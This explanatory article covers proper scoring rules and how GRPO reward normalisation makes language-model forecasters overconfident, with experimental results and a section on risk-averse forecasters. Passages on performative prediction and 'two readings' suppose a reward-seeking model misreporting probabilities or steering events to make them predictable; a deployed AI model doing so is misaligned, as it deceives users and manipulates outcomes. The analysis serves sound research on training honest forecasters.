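# When proper scoring rules stop eliciting honest probabilities from trained agents

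## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and what it assumes

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, the rule computes a score from that 70% and whether it rained. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasting methods, experimenters use them to pay subjects for careful guesses, and AI researchers use them as the reward when they train language models to predict events. All of them want a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster scores best, on average, by stating the probability it actually holds.

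The statistician I. J. Good had the idea by 1952, and John McCarthy published a paper on it in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that he had imagined someone paying a weatherman based on the weatherman's stated probabilities and the weather that followed. The payer wants the weatherman's real opinion, which constrains the payment rule.

### The definition and a short proof

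*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines proper scoring rules in terms of average scores. Let Q be the forecaster's belief, P the forecaster's report, and S(P, Q) the average score for reporting P if outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so no report has a higher average score than Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so every other report has a lower average score.

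Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is 1 minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 0.7 scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not.

To see that the quadratic score is strictly proper, call the belief p and the report r. The squared gap is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so on average it is

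p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

The expected score is then

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the expected score otherwise, so the honest report gives the highest expected score. With p = 0.7, an honest report scores 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 on average. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 scores 0.75, because both miss by 0.2, and reporting 1 scores 0.70.

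The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is strictly proper too. With p = 0.7, an honest report scores about −0.61 on average and a report of 0.9 scores about −0.76. The quadratic score never falls below 0, but a forecaster who reports 0 for an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Language models are trained on the log score before anyone asks them for a forecast. It is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train them to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

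Some natural-looking rules do not make the honest report the single best one. Suppose the score is the probability given to what happened, without the logarithm. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports r then scores 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) on average. This is 0.58 for an honest report and 0.70 for a report of 1, so the linear score rewards exaggeration. Another rule gives 1 point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 if it does not. It is proper but not strictly proper, because at p = 0.7 every report above one half has the same expected score of 0.7. An honest report therefore scores no better on average than a report of 0.99.

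### Predictability and error

In the expected quadratic score, the last subtracted term, (p − r)², is the penalty for reporting a probability r that differs from p. The middle term, p(1 − p), measures how hard the event is to predict. It is largest for a fair coin toss and shrinks to zero as the event approaches certainty, so an honest forecaster averages only 0.75 on the coin toss but about 0.99 when p = 0.99.

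The predictability term makes forecasters harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, because weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. But the term is partly useful for designing incentives, because it rewards research. Suppose an hour of reading would move the forecaster's belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Honest reports would then have expected scores of 0.91 or 0.75, for an average of 0.83, compared with 0.79 without the reading.

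A forecaster can make an event more predictable by learning about it or by changing it, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. If our forecaster could raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.95, an honest report would earn about 0.95 instead of 0.79. Even if raising the probability required a report that was wrong by 0.4, the forecaster would still score higher than 0.79. The predictability term is harmless only as long as the forecaster cannot change the event's probability.

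The general theory shows that choosing a different score does not avoid the problem. For the quadratic score, the honest forecaster's expected score plotted against the belief p is a bowl-shaped curve, 1 − p(1 − p), with height 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. Choosing a report r amounts to choosing the tangent to this curve at r, and the expected score is the height of that tangent at the true belief. The tangent at 0.9 has height 0.91 there and slope 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is 0.91 − 0.16 = 0.75, as before. Because the curve bends upwards, each tangent lies below it except at the point of contact, so the forecaster does best by reporting p.

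Any strictly convex curve (one that bends upwards everywhere) yields a strictly proper score in this way. Conversely, given a mild condition on infinite scores, every strictly proper score comes from such a curve. The result is named after Leonard Savage, for his 1971 paper, but several people contributed to it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it from McCarthy's version for finitely many outcomes, through an extension by Hendrickson and Buehler, to the complete version that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007.

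Under any strictly proper score, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability. It therefore varies with that probability and is highest at one of the two certainties, 0 or 1. This gives a forecaster who can influence events an incentive to make them predictable, whichever strictly proper score is used.

### The assumptions

The proof above treats p as fixed while r varies, so it assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event. Most later work makes the same assumption, usually without stating it. It can fail for economic forecasts, epidemic warnings and advice to a decision-maker.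 When p depends on r, the predictability term changes with the report, so the forecaster has a reason to care about that term as well as the error.

The proof also assumes that the score depends only on this report and this outcome. A sum of proper scores is still proper, but other combinations may not be. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery note that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The divisor depends on what happened, so a good forecast counts for more after some outcomes than after others. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of gaming the quadratic version shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. A prize for the best forecaster in a group violates the assumption more directly,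 because the value of a report then depends on what the rivals reported.

Properness concerns the expected score, so it guarantees honest reporting only if the forecaster's reward is linear in the score, with each extra point worth the same as the last. Multiplying every score by ten or adding a constant doesn't change the best report. But a person who dislikes risk, or who gets a bonus only above some threshold, is maximising the average of a nonlinear function of the score, and the best report is then usually not the honest probability p.

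Finally, the guarantee assumes that the payoff from one question is not linked to the forecaster's other payoffs. Consider a farmer who will lose a crop if it rains and who also earns money from forecasting rain. If each dollar is worth the same to him, as the previous assumption requires, the crop gives him no reason to misreport, because its expected value is the same whatever he reports. If a dollar matters more in a bad year, he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain, because a higher forecast earns him more when he loses the crop. Even with linear rewards, a link can distort forecasts if the report itself changes the other payoff. For instance, one forecast might change which questions come next and how hard they are.

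### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning gives each of a system's actions a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. To use a scoring rule as the reward, researchers typically ask a language model about an event whose outcome is already known, but show it only what people knew beforehand. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability, and the researchers score that probability against what happened.

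The adjustment usually follows a policy gradient. A language model samples its answer to a question, and each possible answer has some probability. A policy-gradient method compares the reward of a sampled answer with a baseline, roughly the average reward for that question. It then changes the model's parameters to make answers above the baseline more likely and answers below it less likely. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes the method this way, with the log score as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version, with eight sampled forecasts for each question and their mean score as the baseline.

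Suppose a model faces many questions of a kind where the answer is yes 70% of the time, and for each one it samples the reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives each report's quadratic score minus the mean of the three scores.

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |
| 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |

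When the event happens, the strongest push is towards 0.9, and when it doesn't, the strongest push is towards 0.5. The model learns to say 0.7 only over many questions, as the pushes towards the extremes cancel. This cancelling depends on keeping the pushes in proportion to the scores. Standard GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) can disrupt it by dividing the pushes by the spread of each group's rewards.

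The method works well in a simple test when the proportions are right. Bereket and Leskovec built a toy model that answers questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability, by choosing a number between 0.01 and 0.99. They trained it with two policy-gradient methods that keep the proportions, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). By the end of training, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.005 with PPO and 0.002 with RLOO.

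The more familiar reward in language-model training, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, does not have this effect. If a model picks "yes" with probability r when "yes" is right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This is the linear score again, and it is highest at r = 1. *SanSi* (2026) points out that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability. Its remedy is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to the option it picked, so a wrong answer gets a lower reward the more confident the model was in it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes the same reward and the identity behind it, which is that the average update equals half the gradient of the Brier score summed over the options.

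Working systems add further terms to the reward, and some of these can change which forecast scores best. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract points when a model's output has the wrong format. They prove that this leaves the best forecast unchanged, provided some model can both forecast optimally and pass the format checks. Turtel and colleagues, however, left out a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, because it trades forecast quality against that closeness. Even the floor that researchers put under the log score to avoid infinite penalties means the score is no longer exactly proper, because below the floor a more extreme report incurs no extra penalty.

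### Two readings of the guarantee

So far, "the forecaster does best by reporting p" has covered two different claims. One is about an agent, such as McCarthy's weatherman, that has a belief, wants a high score, and picks the report with the highest expected score. The other is about a training process. If updates follow the average score, they push a model's outputs towards the probabilities with which events occur, whether or not the model wants a high score. Gneiting and Raftery make a similar distinction between eliciting an opinion from a person and estimating the parameters of a statistical model. In the latter case, a statistician picks the parameters with the best average score on past data, without assuming that the parameters have goals.

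A language model trained on scores could fall under either description. The reward in a policy gradient is a number that sets the size and direction of an update. The procedure works whether or not the model represents that number, and a model can become a good forecaster by learning to weigh evidence without ever considering a score. But today's models have already been pretrained on a lot of text about rewards, so some of their reasoning may well be about how to score highly, and training on scores could strengthen that reasoning. Which of these happens is an empirical question that the mathematics of scoring rules does not settle.

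The readings can even lead to different reports. In *SanSi*, the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability stated for that answer. Suppose "yes" is correct 70% of the time. A model that gives "yes" probability r, and picks it that often, gets an average reward of (0.7 − r)(2r − 1). This is 0 at r = 0.7 and reaches its maximum of 0.02 at r = 0.6, so an agent deliberately maximising the reward would report 0.6. The training update instead treats the reward as a fixed number attached to the answer given. It does not account for how a different stated probability would have changed that number, so it settles at 0.7, the honest probability.

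More important for safety, the readings imply different sources of failure. Suppose that forecasts will influence events once people use the model. A deliberate score-maximiser might exploit that influence as soon as it noticed it, but training can reinforce such exploitation only if the influence affected the rewards. Turtel and colleagues trained on news events that had already resolved, so no forecast could have earned a higher score by altering an outcome. When outcomes do respond to forecasts, the design of the updates also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each update improves the report while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, repeated updates lead under suitable conditions to accurate forecasts (fixed points), whereas choosing report and outcome jointly generally does not.

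The training reading has its own weakness. The theorem identifies the optimum, but we can infer little from it about where a finite run of training will stop. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five strictly proper scores, keeping the data, number of steps and settings the same. An ideal forecaster would give identical reports under all five. On unseen questions, the trained models' quadratic scores ranged from 0.827 to 0.835, up from 0.814 before training. Their calibration differed more. The average gap between stated probability and frequency fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the log score, but only to 0.095 with a score that concentrates its incentives near 50%. Most of these runs used a single random seed, so the exact ranking may not hold up, but training with a shared optimum clearly did not produce identical forecasters.

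### What "honest" can mean for a trained model

A report is honest if it equals the forecaster's belief. This definition is clear enough when the forecaster is a person. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that they extend it to AI systems by assuming that a model has explicit beliefs with which its reports can agree or disagree.

Calibration is too weak to substitute for honesty, although it can be defined without reference to belief. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% of the events happened. A model that answered 28.5% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would reveal nothing about any particular event. Its quadratic score would be 0.796, below that of the untrained model.

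Ye and colleagues take a better approach, in which their system searches a dated news archive before it forecasts. They compare three probabilities: the best forecast from everything in the archive, the best forecast from what the system found, and the forecast it gave. On average, the loss from imperfect forecasting is the sum of an information gap, between the first and second probabilities, and a reporting gap, between the second and third. The earlier forecaster has evidence that supports 0.7, and an hour of reading would have led it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chances. If it reports 0.8, it falls short of the best possible score by 0.05 on average. Of that, 0.04 is the information gap, which comes from what it hadn't read, and 0.01 is the reporting gap, the only part that has to do with honesty.

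We can call a trained model honest when its reporting gap is zero, meaning that it states the probability its evidence supports. This definition requires no view about the model's inner life, and a strictly proper score directly encourages honesty in this sense. But the definition also counts a sincere mistake as a departure from honesty. Suppose the evidence supports 0.7. A model that misreads it and sincerely arrives at 0.8 has the same reporting gap as one that works out 0.7 but reports 0.8 because it expects a better score. The scoring rule receives only the 0.8, so distinguishing the two models requires other evidence, such as their written reasoning or whether the error disappears when the incentive to exaggerate is removed.

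## Language models trained with GRPO to forecast uncertain events

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train language models on mathematics, and others soon used it to train forecasters, with strictly proper scores as the reward. Some of these forecasters learned to report probabilities near 0 or 1 for events that were far from certain. This happened because GRPO rescales the scores before the model learns from them, and the rescaled scores are no longer proper.

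### From scores to updates

For each training question, GRPO samples a group of answers from the model, typically between 4 and 16, each ending in a probability. These probabilities are all scored against the same yes-or-no outcome. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes an answer more or less likely, and how strongly.

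The model in the earlier example samples the reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on questions where the answer is yes 70% of the time. Its three quadratic scores have a standard deviation of 0.100 when the answer is yes and 0.229 when it is no. Dividing by these standard deviations gives the following advantages.

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | +1.16 | −0.59 |
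| 0.7 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | +1.07 | −1.28 | +0.36 |

Before the division, only the honest report, 0.7, had a positive average. Now 0.9 has the highest average, so training favours it. Under the plain quadratic score, a report of 0.9 gains against the group mean when the event happens and loses nearly three times as much when it doesn't. That occasional large loss deters exaggeration, and the division shrinks it to roughly the size of the gain. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, gave essentially this explanation when they found that GRPO had made their forecaster overconfident.

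### Why the mean is harmless and the spread is not

Subtracting the mean lowers every score in the group by the same amount. The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers must add up to one, so training can't raise or lower them all together, and an equal change to every score has no effect. However, the group's mean includes the answer's own score, which makes the update slightly smaller. Ye and colleagues prove that with G answers in a group, the expected update is exactly 1 − 1/G times what it would be without the subtraction. With groups of eight, the expected update is an eighth smaller but has the same direction.

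The division is different because the spread depends on the outcome. Let p be the true probability, and let s₁(r) and s₀(r) be the scores of a report r if the event does and does not happen. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean scores of the model's reports in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ for the standard deviations. In a large group, the average advantage of r is approximately

p · (s₁(r) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (s₀(r) − μ₀)/σ₀.

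Bereket and Leskovec derived this expression. Without the divisors σ₁ and σ₀, it would be the expected score of r minus a constant and would be highest at r = p. The divisors change the weight on "yes" from p to p/σ₁ and the weight on "no" from 1 − p to (1 − p)/σ₀. The update therefore favours the report that a forecaster with a different belief would honestly give.

Ye and colleagues derived that belief for any number of outcomes. They divide each outcome's probability by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to one. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 and the spread is three times as large under "no" as under "yes", the weights are 0.7 and 0.3/3 = 0.1, and the target belief is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. In the table above, where the ratio of the spreads is about 2.3, the target is 0.84, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.7. The formula leaves the probabilities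 unchanged only if the spreads are equal under all outcomes.

They also show why no choice of score can fix the problem with dividing by the spread. Multiplying every score for a "no" outcome by ten gives a badly improper rule, under which a forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.19. But the spread for "no" also grows tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. GRPO with the division therefore makes the same updates under the proper and improper rules, and cannot be training the model towards each rule's best report.

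The bias appears only when the same question could have turned out differently, so it doesn't affect mathematics problems with one right answer. For a given set of answers, such a problem has only one possible spread of rewards, so dividing by that spread changes how much the problem counts in training but not which answer is best.

### How the error feeds on itself

The spreads depend on what the model currently reports. When its reports are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, the spreads under "yes" and "no" are equal by symmetry, and Bereket and Leskovec confirmed by simulation that the advantages are then close to correct. The advantages become less accurate once the model has learned something and its reports cluster around a value such as 0.7. Moving a report from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the quadratic score by about 0.006 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.014 if it doesn't, so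 the same small scatter in the reports produces a spread 7/3 times as large under "no" as under "yes".

When reports cluster around r, the spread of scores if the event doesn't happen is r/(1 − r) times the spread if it does, for every smooth strictly proper score. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes r can't expect to gain from a small change in the report. The change's effect on the score if the event happens, weighted by r, must therefore cancel its effect if the event doesn't happen, weighted by 1 − r. Bereket and Leskovec conjectured that the bias extends beyond the log and quadratic scores they examined, and this calculation confirms it for tightly clustered reports.

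The odds of the distorted target (its probability of yes divided by its probability of no) are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model reports about 0.7, the target is 0.845. When the reports reach 0.845, the target moves to 0.927, and when they reach 0.927, it moves to 0.967. In this example, the report meets the target only in the limit of certainty. The pull is upwards for any true probability above one half and downwards for any below it. At exactly one half there is no pull.

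In one of Bereket and Leskovec's GRPO runs, the reward on validation questions began to fall early in training while the updates kept pushing the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. A model that deliberately sought reward would not exaggerate in this way, because exaggeration lowers its expected score. The update rule caused the overconfidence, and explaining it requires no assumption about the model's goals.

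### The experiments of Bereket and Leskovec

The synthetic task is the one from the previous section, where a toy model learned well-calibrated forecasts for 20 categories with PPO and RLOO. Bereket and Leskovec drew each category's true rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes at those rates. With the log score as the reward, they compared four algorithms that differ mainly in the baseline and the division. PPO subtracts the prediction of a second, learned model, while RLOO subtracts the mean score of the other answers in the group. The other two are standard GRPO and GRPO without the division.

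In a second test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on results from a laboratory experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time. For each question, the model estimated the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of cell activity described by 15 marker genes. The test questions were about genes the model had not seen in training. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

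| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it, which matches the odds calculation. These extreme predictions explain the size of the error. True rates drawn uniformly between one half and one average about 0.75, so predicting 0.99 for all of them is about 0.24 too high on average.

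Accuracy did not suffer because the distortion pushes reports away from one half but not across it. A developer who checked only whether the model favoured the right answer would therefore have missed it. However, the model lost the ability to distinguish a 60% event from a 95% one. One measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question, with ties counting half. On the synthetic task, it was 0.75 with GRPO and 0.82 with the other three algorithms. On the CRISPR task, it was 0.69 with GRPO and 0.72 with the others.

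The CRISPR comparison has some limits. Strong effects are rare in the real data, but Bereket and Leskovec balanced the questions so that half involved a strong effect. They also evaluated the GRPO model at the same late point in training as the others, to see what it converged to. A developer who stopped training when the validation reward peaked would have gotten a less overconfident model, but also a less trained one.

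### The same bias on news and market questions

Forecasts of public events show the same pattern. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts are appropriate for some questions, so these shares do not measure error directly, but forecasts of exactly 0 are hard to defend. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that the chance was almost zero but answered 0.000.

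Ye and colleagues, the developers of AlphaBet, ran the most careful test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division, using first the quadratic score and then the log score as the reward. Many of their questions have several options, so they measure error by adding up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over the options, which gives a number between 0 (perfect) and 2. After 39 training steps with the quadratic reward, the error was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the log reward, it was 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model's error was 0.731. Giving every option the same probability would have yielded 0.771, slightly better than the model trained with the log reward and the division.

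About half of the gap between the two runs with the quadratic reward comes from unusable answers rather than miscalibration. Ye and colleagues give such answers the worst possible error, and there were 121 among 3,188 forecasts with the division, compared with 3 without it. Unusable answers explain none of the gap between the log runs, which had 10 with the division and 13 without. In each pair, removing the division still significantly improved both scores on the forecasts that were valid in both runs, including the score that had not served as the reward. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the models trained with it were more confident than those trained without it.

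### When the distortion does not exaggerate

Training can produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is sharper than the truth if the less likely outcomes have the wider spreads, as they do when the model already favours the more likely outcomes. If the model favours the less likely ones, the target can be too flat. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7 but the model's reports cluster around 0.3. The spread is then 7/3 times as large under "yes" as under "no", and the target is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the forecast in the right direction, but towards a value that is too cautious.

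With three or more outcomes, the division can also move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores are three times as spread out when the second candidate wins as when either of the others does. The target becomes 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, which ranks the third candidate above the second. A check that looks only for overly extreme forecasts would miss such errors.

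The formula describes the incentive at one moment in training, for fixed evidence. AlphaBet's answers to a single question may rest on different searches, and its targets shift as the model changes. The theory therefore shows that the incentive is wrong, but the evidence that the models became overconfident comes from the training runs.

### Other changes to the reward

Training systems alter rewards and updates in several other ways, most of them safer than the division. GRPO and PPO both clip their updates, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model's behaviour. Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping threshold from 0.2 down to 0.001, which makes clipping far more frequent. Standard GRPO's calibration error stayed at 0.239, and the other algorithms' errors never rose above 0.008.

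The harm done by a floor under the log score depends on where developers put it. Ye and colleagues put it under the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, counting anything below 0.001 as 0.001. If an event has a true probability of 0.0005, a report of 0 then scores the same as the honest report when the event happens and slightly better when it doesn't. Reporting 0 remains better than reporting honestly up to a true probability of about 0.0027. Turtel and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of five scores, instead raised reports below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered reports above 0.999 to 0.999 before scoring them. All reports below 0.001 then tie, and the honest one is among the best, so the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. Both versions cause problems only for events whose outcome is nearly certain.

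Adding a threshold bonus to a proper score can preserve or remove the incentive to report honestly. A bonus for being on the right side of 50% is itself a proper score, so adding it to the quadratic score (1 minus the squared error) leaves the honest report best. A bonus of 0.1 for reporting at least 0.9 when the event happens, however, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 0.8 expects 0.84 from an honest report, but 0.83 + 0.08 = 0.91 from a report of 0.9. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) use a bonus that avoids this problem. Their model answers an open question and states its confidence, and it earns extra reward for a correct answer. Because the extra reward does not depend on the stated confidence, it gives the model no reason to misstate that confidence. When they rewarded only correctness, calibration suffered.

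Penalties for missing or malformed forecasts are safe if an honest forecast always has a higher expected score than no forecast. Honest forecasts average at least 0.75 under the quadratic score, so any reward below that for not forecasting meets this condition. *FutureWorld* (2026) and Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* both give invalid answers the lowest possible reward. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.55 for not submitting a forecast. An honest forecaster still does better by submitting, but a model that reports 0.99 on events that are really coin tosses averages only 0.51 and would score higher by not submitting. In the paper's experiment, however, the share of questions with a submitted forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

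The software is a less visible source of bias. Many systems use one program to sample answers and another to compute updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same answer. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, this mismatch biases the updates and destabilises training. The developers reweighted the advantages to correct for it.

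### What forecasting systems do about it

The usual fix is to remove the division by the spread. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did this to preserve the penalty for large errors. Chandak and colleagues did it to make updates steadier, because dividing by a very small spread can magnify trivial differences between answers. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 study and AlphaBet dropped the division explicitly to preserve the incentives of the proper score. The forecasting company Mantic also left it out when it trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with the quadratic score. The model's score on a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. Its new score was slightly higher than that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models in the comparison.

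Deleting the division removes a control on the size of the updates. The model that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained without it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer or produced gibberish. They added penalties for such text and moved to a larger training set of 110,000 questions, after which gibberish was rarer and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Trained on the larger set without the division, the model reached a quadratic score of 0.808, up from 0.785 before training, and its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.054. The market's prices scored 0.849. A bounded score helps because it limits the update that a single bad forecast can cause. Mantic likewise found training steadier with the quadratic score, which is bounded, than with the log score.

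AlphaBet, which includes the repair, forecasts each event on several dates and scores each forecast separately. On Forecast-Dojo, the set of Polymarket questions used in the tests above, full training reduced GLM-4.5-Air's error from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the error fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, had errors of 0.624 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.497 on FutureX.

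To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and had each model forecast from both collections. The trained model's error was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's when both used the same articles, while switching to the articles found by the trained model reduced a given model's error by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, which is the part of the task that the division distorts.

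It is not always clear whether a system includes the repair. Afifi and colleagues describe their algorithm simply as GRPO. Their model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, which suggests that training did not push its forecasts strongly towards the extremes. But they trained for only 33 steps, and in AlphaBet's runs the damage from the division built up gradually.

Some training methods avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO to match the market price of each question instead of its eventual outcome. The price is a fixed target, like the answer to a maths problem, so the division cannot reweight outcomes. But this training does not reward a model for forecasting better than the market, and many questions have no market. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends training without reinforcement learning when the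 right answers are known and the model outputs its probabilities directly. Developers can then adjust the model using the exact gradient of the score, with no sampled group to normalise. This is harder with a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its probability then depends on sampled text.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) replaces the outcome-based reward with marks that another language model, GLM-5.2, gives the DeepForecaster agents according to a rubric. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cannot make such a reward proper. It encourages honest probabilities only if the marks, averaged over the outcomes that could have occurred, are highest for the probability that the evidence supports.

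## Risk-averse subjects and contests that pay only the winner

GRPO distorts a forecaster's scores before the forecaster learns from them. Honest reporting can also fail when the scores are undistorted, because the forecaster may not value every point equally. A laboratory subject may care more about avoiding a bad payment than about slightly improving a good one, and a contestant may care only about finishing first. Both maximise the average of some function u of the score, not the average score.

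### The best report when utility is curved

Economists call u a utility function. If u is concave, each extra point is worth less than the one before, and the forecaster is risk-averse. If it is convex, each extra point is worth more, and the forecaster seeks risk.

Under the quadratic score, a report r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. A forecaster with belief p therefore picks the r that maximises

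p · u(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) · u(1 − r²).

A small increase in r raises the first score at the rate 2(1 − r) and lowers the second at the rate 2r. The slope of u, written u′, converts each change into utility. At the best report the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(score if yes)/u′(score if no).

The reported odds of a yes are the believed odds multiplied by a ratio, the value of an extra point after a yes divided by its value after a no. For a risk-neutral forecaster this ratio is 1, so r = p. A risk-averse forecaster values an extra point less when the score is already high. One who expects a yes will score higher after a yes than after a no, so the ratio is below 1 and the forecaster shades the report towards one half.

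Suppose u is the square root of the score, so that its slope at a score s is 1/(2√s), and the forecaster believes the event has probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A report of 0.737 earns 0.931 if the event happens and 0.457 if it doesn't. An extra point is worth √(0.457/0.931) ≈ 0.70 times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Multiplying 4 by 0.70 gives 2.8, the odds for a probability of 0.737, so the best report is about 0.74.

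If u is instead the square of the score, the equation simplifies to r = 3p − 1. For a belief of 0.8 this gives r = 1.4, which is above the highest possible report of 1. Expected utility keeps rising up to that limit, so the forecaster reports certainty and gets an expected utility of 0.80, against 0.76 for the honest report.

| Belief | Best report, square-root utility | Best report, squared utility |
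|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 1 |

Someone who knew that the forecaster had square-root utility could infer the belief of 0.8 from the report of 0.74, because each report comes from exactly one belief. Under squared utility, every belief of two thirds or more produces a report of 1, so the exact belief can't be recovered from that report.

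Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that under any smooth strictly proper score that treats yes and no alike, not just the quadratic score, a risk-averse forecaster's report lies between one half and the belief, and moves closer to one half as risk aversion increases. The size of the payments can also matter. In one case that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller solve exactly, the forecaster has utility −e^(−αx) from a payment x and earns b times the log score, and the reported odds are the believed odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). With αb = 1, a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.67. Cutting the payments to a tenth raises the report to 0.78, but it also gives the forecaster less reason to think hard.

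Scaling the payments doesn't change the best report for a forecaster with square-root utility, but adding a flat fee moves it closer to the forecaster's belief. If the forecaster gets 10 points for taking part and considers them together with the score payment, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is 0.796. People will therefore shade their reports strongly over small payments only if they evaluate those payments separately from the rest of their money.

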